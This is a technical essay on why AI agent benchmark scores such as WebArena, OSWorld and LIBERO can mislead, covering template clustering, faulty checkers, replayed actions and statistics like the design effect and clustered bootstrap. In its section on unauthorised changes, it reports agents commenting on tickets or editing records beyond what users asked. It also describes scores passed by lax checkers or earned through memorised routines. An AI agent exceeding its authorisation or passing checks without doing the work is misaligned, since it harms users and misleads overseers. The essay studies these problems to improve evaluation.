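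The point is also easier to earn for a larger group. An agent with an independent 10% chance of solving each task has a 27% chance of earning the point for a group of three tasks and an 88% chance for a group of 20. In this respect the score resembles pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds.

Patel and colleagues report that training on mixture B increased the number of solved tasks by 31% but the number of capabilities by only 24%, which suggests that the agent became more consistent within capabilities. This indicator is rough because trivial tasks count towards the first figure but not the second. They also acknowledge that another way of grouping the templates might work better. For example, a template can join a group because it resembles one member, even if it has little in common with the rest.

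### STeP and its hand-written policies

STeP led the WebArena leaderboard in 2024 because of its hand-written routines, called policies. It scored 35.8%, more than double the best result from the original paper and over ten points ahead of the next agent. One policy opens a user's profile, which several forum tasks require, by adding "/user/" and the user's name to the site's address.

The criticism by Kapoor and colleagues depends on what WebArena is meant to measure. If it measures a fixed set of jobs on known websites, a useful agent should still cope when a site changes, and the profile policy would fail as soon as the forum changed its URL format. They add that an agent may call policies dozens of times in one task, so small chances of failure accumulate. An agent with a 2% chance of failure at each of 24 calls would finish 62% of its tasks. That calculation assumes the failures are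 independent, but a changed URL format would break the same policy every time.

If WebArena is meant to measure skill at web tasks in general, the objection is more serious, because the policies would be useless on a new website. Kapoor and colleagues predicted that STeP's accuracy would be drastically lower on unseen sites. They did not test this prediction, but it follows fairly directly from how the policies work.

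They also found that STeP's developers had left eight tasks out of the evaluation and that the developers' code marked some incorrectly completed tasks as correct. The forum's limit on how often a user can post probably lowered the score, because it makes posting tasks more likely to fail when an agent attempts them one after another.

Kapoor and colleagues concede that STeP's developers had a different aim, to combine policies for a fixed set of tasks known in advance. The design suits that purpose, but the score misleads people who use the leaderboard to choose an agent for other work.

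Averaging the scores differently would not have corrected this, because a developer who writes policies for many templates raises the task average, the template average and the capability score together. Measuring how much of the skill comes from the agent itself would require templates or websites that the developer had not seen.

Some later agents have received milder forms of help with the sites. *Surfer 2* (2025) gave its agent short prompts for different categories of WebArena task, loosely inspired by prompts that OpenAI had written for individual sites. ColorBrowserAgent, listed at 71.2% in the company Steel.dev's public table of agent results, has a step that generates prior knowledge about a site. Such help leaves the agent to work out the steps, so it weakens claims about new websites less than a complete policy does, but part of the score still comes from preparation for these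 specific sites.

### What WebArena Verified repaired

*WebChoreArena* (2025) reports that vague instructions in the original WebArena often caused the checker to reject reasonable answers, so even a fully general agent could lose points. WebChoreArena is a harder benchmark built on four of the same websites. It keeps the template method, with about 4.5 tasks per template, but its annotators were told to remove ambiguities.

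In *WebArena Verified*, El Hattami, Thakkar and colleagues (2025) audited all 812 tasks. They clarified ambiguous instructions, corrected checks that did not fit their tasks and replaced the rule that accepts any reply containing the right words. For their baseline agent, these repairs reduced false negatives (correct results marked as failures) by about 11%. In the project's software release, ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified* (2026), the team thanks two of WebArena's original creators for their guidance.

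One ambiguous task originally asked for the "full address" of every US international airport within 60 km of Niagara Falls by road. Agents interpreted this phrase differently, and one on the leaderboard replied with a sentence that included a street, town and county. According to ServiceNow's *v1.0.0*, the repaired task requires each airport's name, state and postal code in separate fields. The sample reply lists two airports, which shows that the agent on the leaderboard had also missed one.

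The original checks could also pass an agent that had failed. In some tasks, the checker looked only at whether the agent reached the right page, so an agent asked to report a figure from that page could pass without reporting it. The new format, described in ServiceNow's *Welcome to WebArena-Verified*, requires the agent to state what kind of operation it performed and whether it succeeded. The checker compares this statement, and any data in the reply, with the values expected for the task. Separately, it checks which pages the agent opened and what it changed, using a recording of the traffic between the browser and the website. Researchers can also use the recording to rescore an old run after a correction, without running the agent again.

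El Hattami and colleagues also report template averages, which keep large templates from dominating the score. These averages also limit the effect of faulty checks. An ambiguous phrase in a template, such as "full address", appears in every instance, so one design mistake can make an agent fail several tasks, but it affects only one of the 241 values in the average. Unlike the capability score, a template average also partly reflects reliability, since an agent that solves one instance in five gets 0.2 for the template instead of full credit. The team also reports 95% confidence intervals, which need a special calculation when tasks share a template.

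WebArena Verified also has a harder subset, which originally had 137 tasks and now has 258. According to ServiceNow's *Hard Subset*, the designers estimated difficulty from the runs of eight agents. They took at most three tasks from each category of single-site task, or two if agents already did well in that category. This limits how much one repeated form of task can contribute. They kept all 48 tasks that involve several sites and, because of contamination, excluded tasks that use only the map.

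None of these repairs adds unseen templates. The file that developers export for an agent includes each task's template number, along with the request and the starting page. Researchers need that number to calculate template averages, but a developer could also use it to select a routine prepared for that template.

### Current scores and unseen web tasks

Scores have risen from 14% to above 70% in three years. The figures for Operator and WebTactix in the table come from Steel.dev. The developers reported those for the repaired benchmark in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* and *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), which describes a family of agents for operating computers.

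| Agent | Date | Version | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | WebArena | 14.4% |
| STeP | 2024 | WebArena | 35.8% |
| OpenAI Operator | January 2025 | WebArena | 58.1% |
| WebTactix | February 2026 | WebArena | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | WebArena Verified | 67.3% |
| NorthCUA Pro | November 2026 | WebArena Verified | 73.9% |

WebTactix's score excludes 13 tasks and would be 73.2% with all 812 included. Scores on the two versions are not interchangeable because the checks differ. NorthCUA Pro solved 600 of the 812 tasks in a single run, for a task average of 73.9%.

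These scores are limited evidence of how well agents handle unseen web tasks, because the templates have been public since 2023 and no score separates the templates that influenced an agent's development from the rest.

Results from other websites provide more direct evidence. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.4 scored 92.8% on Online-Mind2Web, another test of browser use. It also quotes a customer who tested the model on about 30,000 homeowners' association and property tax websites. The customer reported that it succeeded on the first attempt 95% of the time, compared with roughly 73% to 79% for earlier models. This testimonial comes from a product announcement and covers a narrow kind of work, but success across so many sites would be hard to explain by routines written for each one.

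*WebArena-Pro* (2026) covers a broader set of applications than WebArena. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, each running in its developer's coding software, both scored 62.3%. GPT-6.1 Sol completed 81.8% of communication tasks but 60.4% of productivity tasks.

The scores of 73.9% on WebArena Verified and 62.3% on WebArena-Pro come from different agents, so the difference doesn't measure a loss on unfamiliar tasks. WebArena-Pro also includes audio and video, which may make it harder. It limits agents to 50 steps, whereas NorthCUA Pro needed at least 50 decisions for 24 of its successes on WebArena Verified. GPT-5.4, by contrast, scored higher on Online-Mind2Web than on WebArena Verified. To measure transfer, researchers would have to compare the same agent on familiar and new templates of similar difficulty.

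The remaining failures on WebArena seem to come partly from general weaknesses. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026), a human review of 165 of the benchmark's tasks, found that common problems in 102 failed runs by GPT-5.5 included scrolling endlessly, answering too early and leaving workflows incomplete. These problems could occur on any website, so reducing them should help beyond WebArena's templates.

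WebArena's sites are also more dependable than much of the web. In *WAREX*, Kara and colleagues (2026) kept the tasks of WebArena and two other benchmarks but simulated common website failures while the agents worked. Success rates dropped significantly on all three, even though the templates had not changed. Training Qwen3-8B on examples of agents recovering from such failures raised its recovery rate by 88.9% in relative terms.

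## How to read a score when successes cluster in a few templates

Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks from ten templates. Two templates have 30 tasks each, and an agent solves all 60. The other eight have five tasks each. For four of these templates, the agent solves one of the five tasks, and for the other four it solves none. Its task average is 64%, because it solved 64 of the 100 tasks. Its template average is 28%, because two templates score 100%, four score 20% and four score 0%.

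Both figures are correct, but they estimate different things. The task average estimates how much work the agent would complete if requests came in the same proportions as in the benchmark, with 60% from the two large templates. It suits a company whose requests follow that pattern. The template average estimates the chance of success on a new instance of a template picked at random from the ten. It suits someone who doesn't know which kinds of task will come up, or who suspects that the large templates are large only because their blanks were easy to fill. METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, uses an intermediate weighting. It weights each task family by the square root of its size, which would give 44% here.

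The two averages also come up when tasks have different numbers of checks. *WebGrader* (2026), a method for training models to build websites, uses a benchmark whose official score averages 647 functional tests, so a website with more tests counts for more. *WebGrader* adds an average that weights the 101 requested websites equally.

Neither average in the example reflects the success rate on any single template. An agent that solved 28% of the tasks in every template would have the same template average, so a report should include the distribution of success rates across templates along with both averages. A list of ten rates is enough here, and a histogram works for hundreds of templates.

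The rates in such a list are rough when templates are small. D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recommend the Wilson interval for success rates based on few attempts. The usual textbook interval has zero width when all attempts succeed or all fail, as if the true rate were known exactly. In their simulations with three attempts per task, the textbook 95% interval contained the true rate only 25% of the time. The Wilson interval runs from 89% to 100% for 30 successes in 30 tasks, and from 4% to 62% for one success in five. The example therefore gives good evidence about the two large templates and very little about any of the small ones.

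### Intraclass correlation and the design effect

How precisely either average estimates success on other templates depends on how similar outcomes are within each template. Statisticians measure this similarity with the intraclass correlation, ρ, the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between templates rather than within them. ρ is 1 if the agent solves either all or none of each template's instances, and 0 if the outcome of one instance doesn't help predict the outcome of another in the same template. For an agent that succeeds 60% of the time with ρ = 0.6, one success in a template raises the expected success rate on its other instances to 84%, and one failure lowers it to 24%.

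*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) applies the same statistic to repeated attempts at a single task. A high value is desirable there because it means the agent behaves consistently, but between instances of a template it means that extra instances add little information.

The loss of information follows from the variance of an average. Take n tasks in templates of m tasks each, and let σ² be the variance of one outcome. If all outcomes were independent, the variance of the task average would be σ²/n. But each task shares its template with m − 1 others, and each such pair adds a covariance of ρσ². Adding these terms gives

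variance of the task average = (σ²/n) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The factor in square brackets is the design effect. Dividing the number of observations by it gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent observations that would carry about as much information. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) explains this for repeated trials of code-editing tasks.

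With 200 tasks in 40 templates of five tasks each and ρ = 0.6, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.6 = 3.4, so the effective sample size is about 59. At a success rate of 60%, the 95% margin of error grows from about 7 percentage points to about 12.5. The table gives the same calculation for other values of ρ and for 200 tasks that come from only ten templates.

| ρ | 40 templates of 5: effective sample | Margin | 10 templates of 20: effective sample | Margin |
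|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | ±6.8 | 200 | ±6.8 |
| 0.1 | 143 | ±8.0 | 69 | ±11.6 |
| 0.3 | 91 | ±10.1 | 30 | ±17.6 |
| 0.6 | 59 | ±12.5 | 16 | ±23.9 |
| 1 | 40 | ±15.2 | 10 | ±30.4 |

Even a weak correlation matters when each template has many tasks. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the example of 25 prompts per template with ρ = 0.1. The design effect is 3.4, the same as for five tasks per template with ρ = 0.6.

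Adding instances to a template soon stops helping, because the template's effective sample size can't exceed 1/ρ. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) derives this limit for repeated judgments of one item by a language model. In its data from one benchmark, ten judgments of an item were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. For the 40 templates with ρ = 0.6, going from five instances each to 50 would raise the number of tasks from 200 to 2,000 but the effective sample size only from 59 to 66. Writing 40 more templates with five instances each would double the effective sample size from 59 to 118.

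The formula assumes templates of equal size. When sizes vary, the large templates contribute most of the covariance, so m should be the template size averaged over tasks rather than over templates. In the opening example, the average over tasks is 20, while the average over templates is ten.

Miller recommends a clustered standard error, which handles templates of unequal size and doesn't require a separate estimate of ρ. For each template, the analyst adds up how far each task's score lies above or below the overall average and squares that sum. The analyst then adds the squares for all templates, takes the square root of the total and divides it by the number of tasks. In the opening example, this gives a standard error of 17 points, compared with 5 points if the 100 tasks were independent. On real evaluations in which several questions share a passage or a mathematics problem, Miller found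 clustered standard errors between 1.1 and 3.05 times as large as the ordinary ones.

### Correlations measured within templates

Few agent benchmarks seem to publish ρ for their templates, but some report enough to estimate it. *WorkBench* (Styles, Miller and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on office work such as cancelling meetings, forwarding emails and reassigning customers. Its 690 tasks come from 69 templates, each with three phrasings and ten tasks. GPT-4 solved 43% of the tasks. It scored 0% or 100% on only 15 of the 69 templates, which Styles and colleagues take as evidence that the tasks within a template are diverse enough to be worth including.

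Fifteen of the 69 templates scored 0% or 100%. All 69 would have done so if instances of a template were interchangeable, and fewer than one would be expected to if outcomes were independent, with a 43% chance of success on every task. If success rates across templates follow a beta distribution, a common choice for modelling rates that vary, fifteen corresponds to a ρ of roughly 0.35. The 690 tasks would then give about as much information as 170 independent ones.

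Some of the variation within templates has little to do with skill. One WorkBench task asks the agent to schedule a meeting with a colleague if the user hasn't met that person in the last seven days. Whether the agent has to do anything depends on which colleague the task names. Of WorkBench's 690 tasks, 122 require no action, and GPT-4 passed 75% of these but only 36% of the others. An agent that often fails to act will pass some instances of a template that mixes the two kinds and fail others, which lowers ρ without showing that the agent can adapt to different instances.

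The correlation may be similar or higher for phone agents. D'Oro and colleagues evaluated three models on DigiWorld, a set of simulated phone apps that varies the data and appearance as well as the values in each template. Within an app, the standard deviation of templates' success rates was about 0.39, or 0.25 after they corrected for noise. At an average success rate of about 41%, 0.25 implies a ρ of about 0.26, and 0.39 implies about 0.63. The correction looks large given that each template's rate was averaged over about 57 attempts, so the higher ρ may be closer to the truth.

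The highest values of ρ come from a test that doesn't involve agents. *DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) turned 118 maintenance rules written by engineers into 6,690 multiple-choice questions. Each question describes a fault in equipment such as a chiller and asks which action fits. Outcomes on questions from the same rule had a ρ of 0.87 to 0.91, so the 6,690 questions carry about as much information as 130 independent ones. Allowing for this correlation increases the best model's margin of error from about 1 point to about 7.5, so the three leading models, whose scores are within one point of each other, can't be ranked.

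These values differ too much for a designer to use one from another benchmark. They also depend on the agent, because two agents can find different templates hard.

### Resampling whole templates

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing many samples from the results and measuring how much the score varies among them. An ordinary bootstrap draws individual tasks, which treats them as independent, while a template-clustered bootstrap draws whole templates with all their tasks.

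*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) uses this method for a benchmark of 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks made from 47 templates. It measures how often agents make changes that the user did not authorise, such as commenting on a support ticket when the user asked only for an email reply. Because the four or five tasks from a template share the same underlying structure, the study treats the 47 templates as its independent units, not the 201 tasks. The calculation has four steps:

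1. Draw 47 templates at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Include every task of each drawn template, and count them twice if the template appears twice.
3. Calculate the score for this artificial benchmark.
4. Repeat the process 10,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores.

To compare two models, the researchers draw the same templates for both. A draw with many hard templates then lowers both scores, so much of its effect cancels out in the difference between them.

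Accounting for clustering makes one of the main results much less precise. Agents made unauthorised changes in 38.8% of runs on ambiguous requests, where they should have asked a question first, and in 8.4% of other runs, a difference of about 30 points. If all 2,211 runs were independent, the 95% interval for this difference would be about 26 to 35 points. The template-clustered interval is wider, at 9.7 to 53.1 points, because the 495 runs on ambiguous requests come from only 11 templates. The difference is still clearly above zero, but its size is very uncertain.

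On the unambiguous tasks, 4.1% of the runs that reached the user's goal included an unauthorised change. When the researchers left out one template at a time, this figure stayed between 3.5% and 4.2%. In the opening example, by contrast, removing one of the large templates would lower the task average from 64% to 49%.

For the opening example, a template-clustered bootstrap gives a 95% interval of about 8% to 87% for the task average. The interval is wide because some bootstrap samples contain neither large template, while others contain one or both several times. The clustered standard error gives an interval of about 30% to 98%. This disagreement suggests that ten templates are too few for either method to be reliable. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a common minimum of about 50 groups. With 11 to 20 groups, tests that should produce false alarms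 5% of the time produce them 8% to 12% of the time. For small evaluations, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends a Bayesian model that estimates each group's success rate together with the overall rate.

### Several levels of resampling

Agent benchmarks often have more than two levels. DigiWorld has apps, templates within each app, configurations of each template, and repeated attempts at each configuration. A configuration is a particular combination of values, data, visual theme and starting screen. Within each app, the hierarchical bootstrap of D'Oro and colleagues draws templates with replacement, then configurations of each drawn template, then attempts at each configuration. It averages the results within each app and then across apps, so every app has equal weight.

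They tested the method by simulating 200 evaluations with known true scores and counting how often the 95% interval contained the true score (the interval's coverage). The simulated benchmark had 15 apps, eight templates per app, 27 configurations per template and three attempts per configuration.

| What the bootstrap resamples | Coverage of the 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Attempts only | 17% |
| Attempts and configurations | 56% |
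| Attempts, configurations and templates | 95% |

An analyst who resampled only attempts would have reported a misleadingly narrow interval in five evaluations out of six. Coverage depends on how much the templates differ. In another simulation, where they differed less, resampling only attempts gave 60% coverage. The full method gave 100%, so its intervals were wider than necessary.

Intervals that are too narrow can also lead people to choose the worse model. D'Oro and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro on each app. For three apps, the ranking was clear under the usual intervals but uncertain under the hierarchical bootstrap. They calculated an expected loss for each app by multiplying the probability of choosing the worse model by the gap between the models. Basing the choice on the bootstrap reduced the total expected loss from 9.8 to 6.0 percentage points.

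Resampling a level means assuming that the tasks on it could have been different. The hierarchical bootstrap never resamples apps, so its intervals don't cover performance on a sixteenth app. *PaintBench* (2026), a test of image editing, also treats its list of tasks as fixed, so its intervals describe how much the average would change with new instances of those tasks, not with other tasks.

A score's standard error can be much larger when the score is used to estimate performance on a wider population of tasks rather than only the tasks tested. In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) simulate an agent that attempts each of 20 tasks 20 times and succeeds in 48% of the 400 attempts. As an estimate for those 20 tasks, the 48% has a standard error of about 2 points, which more attempts would reduce. As an estimate for the population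 the tasks came from, it has a standard error of 7.3 points, most of which would remain however often the agent repeated the same tasks. Counting the 400 attempts as 400 independent tasks gives a standard error of 2.5 points, which greatly understates the uncertainty about the wider population.

Likewise, only new templates reduce the uncertainty about performance on templates in general. Even with more templates, a bootstrap treats those in the benchmark as a random sample of the work that matters. Designers usually choose templates deliberately, and a bootstrap cannot account for the kinds of task they left out.

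### Why successes concentrate in some templates

A high ρ justifies a wide margin of error, but it doesn't show that an agent has memorised anything. If templates differed enough in difficulty, an agent with no stored routines would solve every instance of some and none of others. Conversely, an agent that had memorised answers to scattered instances would leave most templates partly solved, and ρ could be low. Allowing for clustering doesn't change the average. The true success rate on new templates could as easily be higher than the score as lower.

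At least three explanations could account for the two fully solved templates in the opening example. The agent may have a narrow procedure that works only on those templates, the templates may be easier than the others, or the checker may accept wrong answers. All three are consistent with the success rates, but follow-up tests can distinguish them.

The checker is worth examining first, because false passes would distort the other tests. An easy way to start is to run a program that does nothing. As with τ-bench's airline tasks, it would pass every WorkBench task that requires no action. Mixtral, one of the weaker models, passed 77% of those tasks and 2% of the rest, so about nine tenths of its successes came from tasks that required no action. D'Oro and colleagues run their checker on each starting state before any agent acts, and remove configurations that already pass.

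People can find other false passes only by reading a sample of the successful runs. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, some runs produced the requested result but also made unauthorised changes, and a checker that looks only for the result would pass them. The study's checker looks for such changes too. To test it, three people judged 106 changes without seeing its verdicts. They reached a clear majority on 78, and the checker's verdict matched theirs on 72 of those. They reached no clear majority on the other 28, because people don't always agree on what counts as authorised.

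If the successes are real, the next step is to check whether the templates are easy. As with the physics puzzles, researchers can test whether people, or agents that never practised the tasks, also do best on these templates. They can also compare templates that need similar numbers of actions. On WorkBench, GPT-4 solved 36% of tasks that required at least one action but only 18% of those that required at least two. If the solved templates need one action and the others need five, that difference alone may explain why the successes cluster.

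To test whether an agent relies on a narrow procedure, researchers need a controlled change to the task (a perturbation) that makes the familiar procedure fail but leaves the task solvable, such as moving a button. A sharp drop in the agent's success rate suggests a narrow procedure if the changed version is no harder for people, or for agents that never practised the original. Success on the changed version suggests that the agent was responding to the task itself, but this evidence covers only that kind of change.

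De Silva and colleagues inverted the conditions in their maintenance questions so that the original answer was no longer correct. The leading model still chose that answer 63% of the time. They conclude that current models recognise the rules as templates instead of evaluating the conditions. The result fits that explanation, but a model that handles negation badly in any setting would make the same mistake. Inverting conditions in questions unrelated to maintenance would help distinguish the two explanations.

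## Replayed actions on OSWorld and in robot manipulation

The narrowest procedure an agent can have is a recording, a fixed list of actions that it repeats whatever happens on the screen. Engineers call this open-loop control, whereas a closed-loop agent looks at the result of its actions before choosing the next ones. Recordings work when a task always starts in the same state and the same actions always have the same effects. Many benchmark designers provide these conditions to make results reproducible.

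### Memorised sequences in Atari games

The problem appeared early in the Arcade Learning Environment, software that lets programs play Atari 2600 games. In almost all of these games, every attempt starts in the same state and a given sequence of actions always leads to the same outcome. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2018) demonstrates the consequences with an algorithm called the Brute. It records the sequences it has tried and their scores, repeats the best sequence so far, and occasionally takes a random action in search of a better one. It can't apply what it learned in one situation to another that looks similar. Even so, in a 2015 comparison it outperformed the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

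Their remedy, "sticky actions", makes the controls slightly unreliable. At each step, there is a 25% chance that the game ignores the agent's new action and repeats the previous one. If a recorded sequence changes action 20 times, the chance that every change takes effect on time is 0.75^20, or about 0.3%, but an agent that watches the screen can correct for the delay.

The table compares the Brute with a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that here chooses its moves from the picture on the screen. The main agent on PHYRE was also a DQN.

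| Game | Brute, normal | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, normal | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute lost more than 60% of its score on every game, while the DQN never lost more than 11%. The Brute lost this much even though both agents had trained with sticky actions before these tests, which gave it the chance to collect new sequences.

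Other researchers had tried to discourage memorisation by varying only the start, for example by making the agent wait for a random number of steps. Machado and colleagues considered this too weak. The game remains deterministic once play begins, so a method like the Brute can store a separate sequence of actions for each starting state. In Freeway, waiting at the start has no effect.

### A replay agent for computers and phones

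D'Oro and colleagues built a similar program for tests in which agents operate computers and phones. For each task, they saved the clicks, taps and keystrokes from a successful attempt by a leading model. Their replay agent, a script of about one megabyte, repeats those actions in order without reading the screen.

They tried it on three benchmarks. OSWorld has 369 tasks in ordinary desktop software, each with one fixed starting state, one goal and one checking script. MobileWorld has 201 fixed phone tasks. They used 96 and left out the rest, which needed outside services, ran on unstable servers or had broken checkers. DigiWorld, their own benchmark, varies the starting conditions.

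| Benchmark | Source of the recordings | Source model's success rate | Replay agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.6% | 71.1% |
| MobileWorld, 96 tasks | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.7% | 41.5% |
| DigiWorld | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.7% | 6.9% |

The half-point difference on OSWorld is about two tasks, so the replay agent essentially tied with the model there. On MobileWorld, the replay agent led by about eight tasks.

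OSWorld's tasks don't come from templates, so its vulnerability to replayed actions is a separate problem from having too few templates. A benchmark can have hundreds of quite different tasks and still be vulnerable if each task exists in only one form.

### Why replay matches pass@k

D'Oro and colleagues also proved what success rate to expect from replay. Suppose the source agent makes k independent attempts at task i and succeeds at each with probability p_i. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p_i)^k. In every other case the replay agent has a successful recording, which works again because the task restarts from the same state and responds in the same way. Therefore

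probability that replay succeeds on task i = 1 − (1 − p_i)^k

This is also the probability that at least one of the k attempts succeeds. Averaged over all N tasks, it gives

expected replay success rate = (1/N) Σ [1 − (1 − p_i)^k] = pass@k

An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task has an expected replay rate of 1 − 0.5^4, or about 94%, after four recorded attempts per task, and 99.9% after ten. With enough attempts, the expected replay rate approaches 100% for any agent that has a nonzero chance of success on every task.

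The gain comes only from tasks the agent solves some of the time. An agent that always solves half the tasks and never solves the other half also averages 50%, but its replay rate stays at 50% however many attempts the researchers record. The formula predicts the tie on OSWorld if Claude Opus 4.6 solved most tasks either reliably or never, or if the recordings came from a single attempt per task.

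The proof assumes a fully deterministic test. Real software departs slightly from this assumption, and robot simulators can depart from it much further. *DexArena* (2026), a benchmark for dexterous robot manipulation, restored the starting states of 4,112 successful demonstrations and repeated the recorded actions in the same version of the simulator. Only 78% succeeded again. The rate was 98% for opening and closing things but 65% for insertion and assembly, probably because small differences matter more when objects touch. If a recording works again with probability r, the expected replay rate falls to r times pass@k. With r = 0.78, the expected rate for the agent with four recorded attempts is 73%.

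D'Oro and colleagues use the result to argue against reporting pass@k for computer use. The measure comes from code generation, where a programmer can run several candidate programs separately and keep one that works. An agent that operates an app changes it with every attempt. If it sends money to the wrong person on the first try, a correct payment on the second doesn't undo the mistake.

### What replay shows about the source model

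The replay agent shows that OSWorld tasks can be solved by replaying actions, but it does not show that Claude Opus 4.6 memorised anything. The script depends on a model having already solved the tasks, and finding a working sequence of actions can take a good deal of reasoning about the screen.

D'Oro and colleagues conclude that static benchmarks largely measure whether an agent knows the right sequence of actions, not whether it can reason about what it sees. Their experiment doesn't establish this, but it does support the narrower concern that a model's training data might include successful attempts at OSWorld's tasks, and that one can't tell from a score on fixed starting states whether the model relied on them.

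The DigiWorld results are some evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 can do more than repeat sequences of actions. It succeeded 45.7% of the time under conditions where replaying recordings of its own successes worked only 6.9% of the time, so most of its successes there required it to respond to what was on the screen. DigiWorld's apps and tasks also differ from OSWorld's, so the 25-point gap between the model's scores on the two doesn't measure memorisation. A direct test would vary the starting states of OSWorld's tasks and run the same model on the old and new versions.

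### How DigiWorld makes recordings fail

DigiWorld has 15 hand-built Android apps for activities such as banking, shopping, listening to music and booking flights. Its 387 task templates produce more than 4,300 instances. Each configuration combines an instance with a data profile (the user's contacts, messages, transactions and other records), a theme and a starting screen. Each app has about ten options for each of these, which makes more than 3.2 million configurations. For example, "Find the most recent transaction" has a different answer in each data profile, and the path to that answer depends on the starting screen. The replay agent still solved only a few simple tasks, such as logging out, where the right button stays in the same place. It failed almost completely on tasks that depend on the data, such as searching and filtering.

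Combining factors at random can create impossible tasks, such as sending $50 from an account that holds $20. The designers' software therefore checks every configuration before any agent runs. It fills in names from the profile's database, so that a task about a room in the smart-home app refers to a room that exists. It also confirms preconditions, such as that the balance covers the transfer or that the user can save another address. These checks, along with the removal of tasks that are already complete at the start, rule out many faulty tasks, but only a successful attempt would prove that an agent can complete a remaining task through the app's screens.

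Variation also shows which changes an agent is sensitive to. Researchers compared configurations that differed in only one factor and measured how far Claude Opus 4.6's success rate moved, in either direction. The average change was 18.6 points for the values in the template, 17.1 for the data profile, 16.1 for the theme and 14.4 for the starting screen. Some of each figure is due to chance, because two success rates from a limited number of attempts will differ even when the change has no effect. This may be partly why the four averages are so similar.

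The average template has more than 8,000 configurations, too many to run, so D'Oro and colleagues sampled them at random, with 20 attempts per template, or 7,740 per model. That is about 21 times as many as a single pass through OSWorld, though many machines working in parallel can finish in a few hours. Repeating one fixed configuration would be simpler, but it would give a precise estimate of success under conditions that no user may ever encounter. The method also requires building apps, and desktop or web versions would need new ones.

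Each DigiWorld configuration is still deterministic, so the objection to random starts in Atari applies in principle. Someone could store a recording for every configuration, but this is impractical with 3.2 million of them.

### Robot arms on LIBERO

A vision-language-action model controls a robot by turning camera images and a written instruction into movements. The usual test is LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as putting a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, counted 79 papers with LIBERO results in March 2026.

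In LIBERO, developers train on 50 human demonstrations of each task and then test on the same tasks. The standard evaluation has four groups of ten tasks, with 50 starting states per task that barely differ. In *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties*, Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues (2026) measured the differences for the group in which the arm has to pick up a named object. The object's starting position is the same in every state for six of the ten tasks, and varies by at most 1.9 cm for the other four. LIBERO is therefore a within-template test whose instances are almost copies of the training examples.

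A policy (the robotics term for a program that chooses a robot's actions) can score highly on LIBERO without understanding instructions. Jiang and colleagues trained a small network that receives a number identifying the task instead of the text. It scored between 92.4% and 100% on the four groups, within one point of the best published result on three of them. They stress that other high-scoring models may still have wider abilities, since a capable model would score highly too.

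To see what high-scoring models had learned, *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025; a different team from WebArena's) changed LIBERO's tasks by altering the objects' appearance or positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself or the surroundings. Three models that scored above 90% on the original tasks fell to 0% or close to it under some of these changes.

Their failures suggest that they were repeating motions from training. When the researchers removed the salad dressing from the scene, the arm still reached for where the bottle had been and closed its gripper. When the researchers put a can of alphabet soup there, the arm picked up the soup. Replacing the instruction with a string of random letters barely changed the movement. One model could put a bowl on the stove and turn on the stove, but it failed when given both tasks in a single instruction.

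Some of these examples are more damaging than others. Nobody had trained the models to refuse a meaningless instruction, and the scene alone sometimes reveals which task the demonstrations showed. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave one model blank instructions, and its success on the group of tasks with named objects hardly changed. It is harder to explain in this way why a model would reach for a missing bottle.

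The models' success rate fell to nearly zero when Fei and colleagues replaced all the images with black frames, so the models depend on camera input and are not literally replay agents. They may, however, use the images mainly to recognise a familiar scene and then carry out the motion that goes with it.

### Which changes cause the collapse

Only some of LIBERO-PRO's changes leave a trained motion usable. In *RageVLA*, Singh and Kanjilal (2026) separated these from the rest when they compared their own policy with published ones. The table averages each model's results over the four groups of tasks. Zhou and colleagues tested OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5. RageVLA is Singh and Kanjilal's policy, in the smaller of its two versions.

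| Model | New appearance | New wording | New surroundings | Swapped positions | New task | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 93% | 97% | 68% | 0% | 0% | 52% |
| π0 | 91% | 91% | 39% | 0% | 0% | 44% |
| π0.5 | 96% | 96% | 53% | 21% | 1% | 53% |
| RageVLA | 72% | 93% | 86% | 59% | 52% | 72% |

A replayed motion still picks up a bottle whose label has changed, because the bottle is in the same place. It fails when two objects trade places or when the task calls for a different object. OpenVLA failed every test of these two types, yet its overall score was 52%, which could be misread as an ability to handle about half of all changes. *HABILIS Brain 0* (2026) reports a similar pattern for its policy, which averaged 51.1% but scored 93.0% on changes in wording, 71.9% on objects, 18.1% on positions and 21.5% on tasks.

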